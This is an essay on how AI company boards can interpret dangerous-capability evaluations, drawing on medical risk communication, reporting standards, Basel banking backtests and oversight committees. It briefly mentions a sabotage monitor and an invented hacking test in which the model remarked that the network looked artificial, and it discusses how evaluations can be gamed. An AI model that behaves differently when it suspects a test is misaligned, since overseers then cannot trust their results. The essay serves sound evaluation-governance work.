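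Many people still get the answer wrong when probabilities are restated as natural frequencies, which are counts of cases. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which the success rate was 24% with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. In the paper's own experiment, many participants turned the counts back into probabilities and tried to calculate with those.

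A short lesson may help more than the format alone. Gigerenzer's *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that only 21% of the 160 gynaecologists answered correctly at first, but 87% did after learning to translate probabilities into natural frequencies. The lesson took one session, so a board committee could fit it into a meeting. Gigerenzer mentions no control group. He also mentions no later test, so the gynaecologists may have forgotten the method within months.

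Natural frequencies suit any safety result that involves alarms. For the sabotage monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, staff could write that only about ten of every 1,010 alarms are real. They would first have to estimate how common sabotage is, and they may have little idea. If they report only the false-alarm rate, they can omit the estimate, and the director may not notice.

### From the drug facts box to a board statement

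Single rates don't need to be restated as frequencies. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) describes a randomised trial in which percentages alone worked as well as percentages combined with frequencies, and sometimes better. Gigerenzer explains that this doesn't contradict his findings, because the trial used single rates, such as the share of patients who had diarrhoea, and readers didn't have to combine them. A model's success rate in a hacking test is also a single rate, so "14%" is clear enough if the number of attempts appears beside it.

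The drug facts box is a one-page table that shows how often each benefit and side effect occurs with and without a drug. In a national randomised trial of 231 people, 68% of those who saw advertisements with the box chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw ordinary advertisements. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for this 37-point difference is roughly 25 to 49 points.

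Another trial, with 2,944 people, addressed the mistake of relying on the wrong measure. Participants chose between a cholesterol drug that reduced heart attacks and one that only lowered cholesterol. Among those who had read a brief explanation of such substitute measures, 71% chose the drug that reduced heart attacks, compared with 59% of those who hadn't. A sentence explaining what a hacking score doesn't measure might help directors in the same way. However, the participants were ordinary consumers, and Schwartz and Woloshin had a financial interest in the subject as co-founders of the company Informulary.

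In the invented test of ten computer networks, the summary for senior staff was "3% success on network attacks; below threshold". A one-page statement based on the same principles might look like this:

| What the board needs to know | Answer |
|---|---|
| The company's claim | The model cannot break into a well-defended network without help |
| The test | Ten attempts on each of ten simulated networks |
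| The result | 3 successes in 100 attempts, all on one network (3 of 10 there, 0 of 90 on the others) |
| The uncertainty | The success rate on networks like these could be as high as about 15% |
| The testers' effort | The team used its best hacking tools on only two networks |
| Reasons for doubt | In several transcripts, the model remarked that the network looked artificial |
| Disagreement | One engineer wanted another week with the new tools |
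| The result that would have stopped the release | The team did not set one |

A director could read this table in about a minute, and would probably ask about the tools before approving the release. A second column with the previous model's results would add the kind of comparison that makes the drug facts box useful. Nobody appears to have tested such a table on directors. A company could do so cheaply by giving the table to half of a group of directors and the usual summary to the other half, then comparing their decisions.

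Better charts could help too. Arawjo has written free software, evalstats, that calculates suitable intervals for small AI tests and draws them as bands of fading colour. He cites research in which readers of such charts judged uncertainty better than readers of bar charts with error bars.

The drug facts box hasn't been adopted, despite good evidence for it. Congress and an advisory committee called on the FDA to consider it, but the agency wanted another three to five years to study the evidence. A more recent review, *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, reports that labels for new cancer drugs included fewer than half of the uncertainties that the FDA's own reviewers considered important. Drug companies write the first draft of those labels, much as AI companies write their own system cards.

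### Do reporting standards make reports more complete?

A one-page statement can include only what the testing team has recorded. Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which a company would complete for each kind of harm and each model. Some fields are simple counts, such as responses per prompt, independent trials and harmful results. Others record how often the procedure detects the harm in a positive control and how often it wrongly suggests danger in an acceptable model.

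Two of the template's fields would be especially useful to a board. One gives the strongest claim the test supports, which is weaker for rarer harms. The other is for harms too rare for any affordable test to rule out, where the company would have to admit this and describe the other evidence it relies on. Most of the fields require no new measurements, but Kaur names no company that uses the template.

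*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a broader standard with more institutional support, and it draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has a three-page template and 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge, including the number of questions, the uncertainty, the elicitation methods and any notable disagreement about the results. If a company can't publish a sensitive detail, it can show the detail to an independent third party, who confirms in the report that it is satisfactory. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a poor test could still score well if the company describes it fully.

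*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), by three of STREAM's creators, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. For 16 of the 23 criteria counted, at least one report fully or partly met the criterion, but none met the other seven. Reporting on individual tests was less complete. For example, the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another.

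The missing details could change a reader's conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a test of practical virology, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version with one correct choice per question. When the test's creators used a harder version that required models to find every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed the experts on three of six tests and possibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

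Governments have begun to issue similar advice. Canada's industry department, ISED, published the Canadian AI Safety Institute's list in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which recommends that evaluators disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflicts of interest. Almost every evaluation should include a confidence interval. For example, if a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, the interval runs from 74% to 89%.

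To compare that model with one that got 87 right, the Canadian advice then checks whether their intervals overlap, which can miss real differences. Arawjo makes the related complaint that official guidance from Canada and the United States calls for intervals without naming methods that work for small tests.

Adoption is voluntary and seems limited. GovAI, the research institute where several of STREAM's creators work, describes the standard in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) as one its researchers have proposed. The Canadian list is part of a series by an international network of government testing bodies, including those of the EU, France and Singapore, but it doesn't bind any company. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, set out a three-tier approach to disclosing biological tests in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025). The approach is meant to balance openness against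 the danger of informing attackers.

Voluntary disclosure can also decline. Stanford CRFM asks AI companies to report on their own practices for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. All nine companies that the index scored in both 2024 and 2025 prepared reports in 2024, but only seven did in 2025. Anthropic was one of the two that didn't.

Medicine has the best evidence on whether reporting standards work. The CONSORT checklist, first published in 1996, lists what a report of a randomised trial should include. In a 2012 Cochrane review, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues found that trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT tended to be reported more completely, though many reports still had gaps. The endorsing journals may have been more careful in other ways. The review did not measure whether doctors made better decisions after reading the reports.

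### The Basel test: a rule that states its own errors

Banks have used a simple decision rule for about thirty years. In 1996, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, let banks use their own value-at-risk models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses, provided they tested the models. Each model estimates a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. The bank counts its misses, the days on which it lost more than that, and a sound model should have about two and a half over 250 trading days.

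With zero to four misses, the model is in the green zone and nothing happens. Five to nine misses put it in the yellow zone, where the supervisor usually requires more capital for each extra miss unless the bank has a good explanation. Ten or more put it in the red zone. The supervisor then presumes the model is faulty, and under the original rules the bank had to hold a third more capital.

If each day has an independent chance p of a miss, the chance of exactly k misses in 250 days is C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days from 250. The chance of a green result is the sum of these chances for zero to four misses.

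| True share of days with a miss | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (a sound model) | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 13% | 65% | 22% |

A sound model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time, while one that misses on 3% of days stays there about 13% of the time. The Basel Committee published both error rates when it set the rule, so anyone could see the trade-off it had accepted. The test often fails to catch a model that misses twice as often as it should, which stays in the green zone 44% of the time. The Committee could have caught more such models by allowing only two misses in the green zone, but 46% of sound models would then have fallen outside it. The yellow zone is a compromise for results that either a sound or a flawed model could easily produce.

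The invented company with the 20% threshold could create similar zones for a test with 400 attempts:

- With 66 successes or fewer, the model is below the threshold.
- With 67 to 93, the company runs more tests under a plan it has already written, or adds safeguards.
- With 94 or more, the company treats the model as above the threshold.

A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would be wrongly cleared about 4% of the time, and one with a true rate of 14% would be correctly cleared about 93% of the time. A statistician can calculate these figures before the test, and the board can decide whether they are acceptable. After the test, directors only have to compare the number of successes with the limits.

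Medicine also offers some evidence that choosing the analysis in advance changes conclusions. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large trials funded by the US government's heart institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Registration prevented researchers from switching to a more favorable outcome later, though treatments may also have become harder to improve on.

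### How people can game a fixed rule

Banks can avoid misses by overstating their risk. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?*, found only two misses in 7,354 trading days at six Canadian banks, when sound models would have produced about 74. Passing this way is expensive because the banks must hold extra capital, and it makes the reported risk figure much less informative.

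The count also doesn't measure the size of a loss. A bank that sells insurance against rare disasters earns a small premium on most days and has few misses until it suffers one enormous loss. Later Basel rules base capital on the average loss in the worst cases, although supervisors still count misses. Banks could also replace a model, as JPMorgan did in 2012, or include fee income that hides trading losses.

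An AI company could game its pass mark by choosing easier tasks, lowering the token budget or repeating the test until the model passed. The written plan therefore has to fix the tasks, the token budget and the number of retests, as well as the pass mark. Even then, a successful attack on a trivial network would count the same as one on a power grid unless the plan weighted them differently.

Some companies have parts of such a rule. According to Reed and colleagues, OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic publishes them for individual tests. But none of the three reports they examined clearly stated what combination of results would have changed its conclusion. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the July edition of a regular comparison of AI companies, also found that company safety frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and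 clear decision authority.

Companies can object that the science is too young for a fixed rule, and that experts should weigh all the evidence together. Reed and colleagues partly accept this. They recommend that companies publish in advance which results would signal a substantial increase in risk, but remain free to revise their interpretation. A company could still release a model after a bad result, but it would have to explain why, and a director would know that it had revised its interpretation.

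### Do expert directors help?

Enron, a US energy company, collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. In response, Congress passed a law requiring listed companies to disclose whether their audit committee includes at least one financial expert and, if not, why not. The expert must understand accounting principles, financial statements and internal controls. After companies objected to a narrow draft definition, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, let people qualify by having supervised accountants, so a former chief executive can often qualify.

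Companies could comply with this rule quickly and at little cost. But it might not have prevented the Enron scandal, which prompted it, because Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the company's audit committee, was a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school.

Investors seem to care how broadly "financial expert" is defined. *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?* (DeFond, Hann and Hu, 2005) found that share prices tended to rise when companies appointed accounting experts to audit committees, but not when they appointed people with broader financial experience. The price rises reflect investors' expectations and don't show whether the experts caught more errors.

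Two studies of banks in the financial crisis had conflicting results. In one of them, *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, Hau and Thum (2009) examined the backgrounds of 593 supervisory board members at the 29 largest German banks. Banks whose boards had less financial experience tended to lose more. State-owned banks had less experienced boards and larger losses than private banks, but they also differed in their business and political ties, so inexperience may not have been the main cause.

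In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), Minton, Taillard and Williamson found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2007–2008 financial crisis and performed worse during it. They concluded that the experts had probably supported this risk-taking because it seemed likely to benefit shareholders. They found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve their plans.

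The findings are compatible if expertise helps directors understand a risk but doesn't make them more cautious. The German boards may have included people who didn't understand what their banks were buying, while the American experts understood it and thought the risk worth taking. A machine-learning expert on an AI company's board could likewise read an evaluation correctly and still favour release. Adding one would help more if directors were misreading the evidence than if they were too willing to take risks.

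### A required statistician or a monitoring committee

A government could require AI companies to disclose whether their board committees include a statistical expert, much as listed companies must do for financial experts. The rule would need to define an expert narrowly, for example as someone who has designed or analysed experiments, because "technology experience" would cover almost every director of an AI company.

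A statistician on the committee would ask about sample sizes, related prompts and repeated tests. But a statistician who had never worked on hacking might accept a narrow interval without noticing that the testers had stopped each attempt at 2 million tokens, so the committee would also need a specialist in elicitation. The other directors might leave every difficult question to the statistician, who would have only one vote and might have seen only the results that managers chose to present.

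An independent monitoring committee, like those that follow drug trials, would fix some of these problems. It could approve the test plan, see every result as it arrived, follow a model across versions and give the board a written opinion. Kaur proposes something similar, arguing that independent evaluators should assess whether a test has enough power and coverage to support the company's claim. She also wants independent bodies to keep some test questions secret so that developers can't train models to pass.

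The cost would be modest for a large company. If five members each spent five days on each of four major releases a year, the work would take 100 working days. By comparison, one team might need 80 to test a single model for the four risks in the EU code. Finding qualified people without ties to the industry would be harder. The members would also need guaranteed access to failed and abandoned tests, and a company in a hurry could still ignore their advice unless the board had agreed to wait for it.

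There is no direct evidence that such a committee would improve decisions about AI models. Drug trials have long used these committees, but the benefit hasn't been clearly proven there either, because sponsors tend to appoint them for larger and riskier trials, which makes trials with and without one hard to compare. The committee for Merck's VIGOR trial had no stopping boundary for heart problems and let the trial continue. This suggests that a committee at an AI company would probably work better with a rule like the Basel test.

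### Which remedies should come first?

The table ranks the remedies mainly by the strength of the evidence that they work. The costs and times are rough estimates for a large AI company.

| Remedy | Evidence | Cost | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer presentation | Randomised trials with large effects, but none with boards | Very low | Days |
| Rules set in advance | Calculable error rates and a before-and-after comparison in medicine | Low, unless the rule requires much larger tests | One release |
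| Complete reporting | More complete reports in medicine, with little evidence about decisions | Low, since companies hold most of the data | One release |
| Independent monitoring committee | Long use in drug trials, but no good comparison | Moderate | Several months |
| Expert directors | Conflicting studies of banks | Low to moderate | Months, or until a seat becomes free |

The order in which a company should act differs slightly from the order of the evidence. Complete reporting has to come before clear presentation, because staff can't put the token budget in a board statement if nobody recorded it. The company also has to set its rule before the test, or managers can choose one that the model has already passed. If a model is about to launch, the board could hire a statistician and an elicitation specialist to advise on that release without waiting for a board seat to become free.
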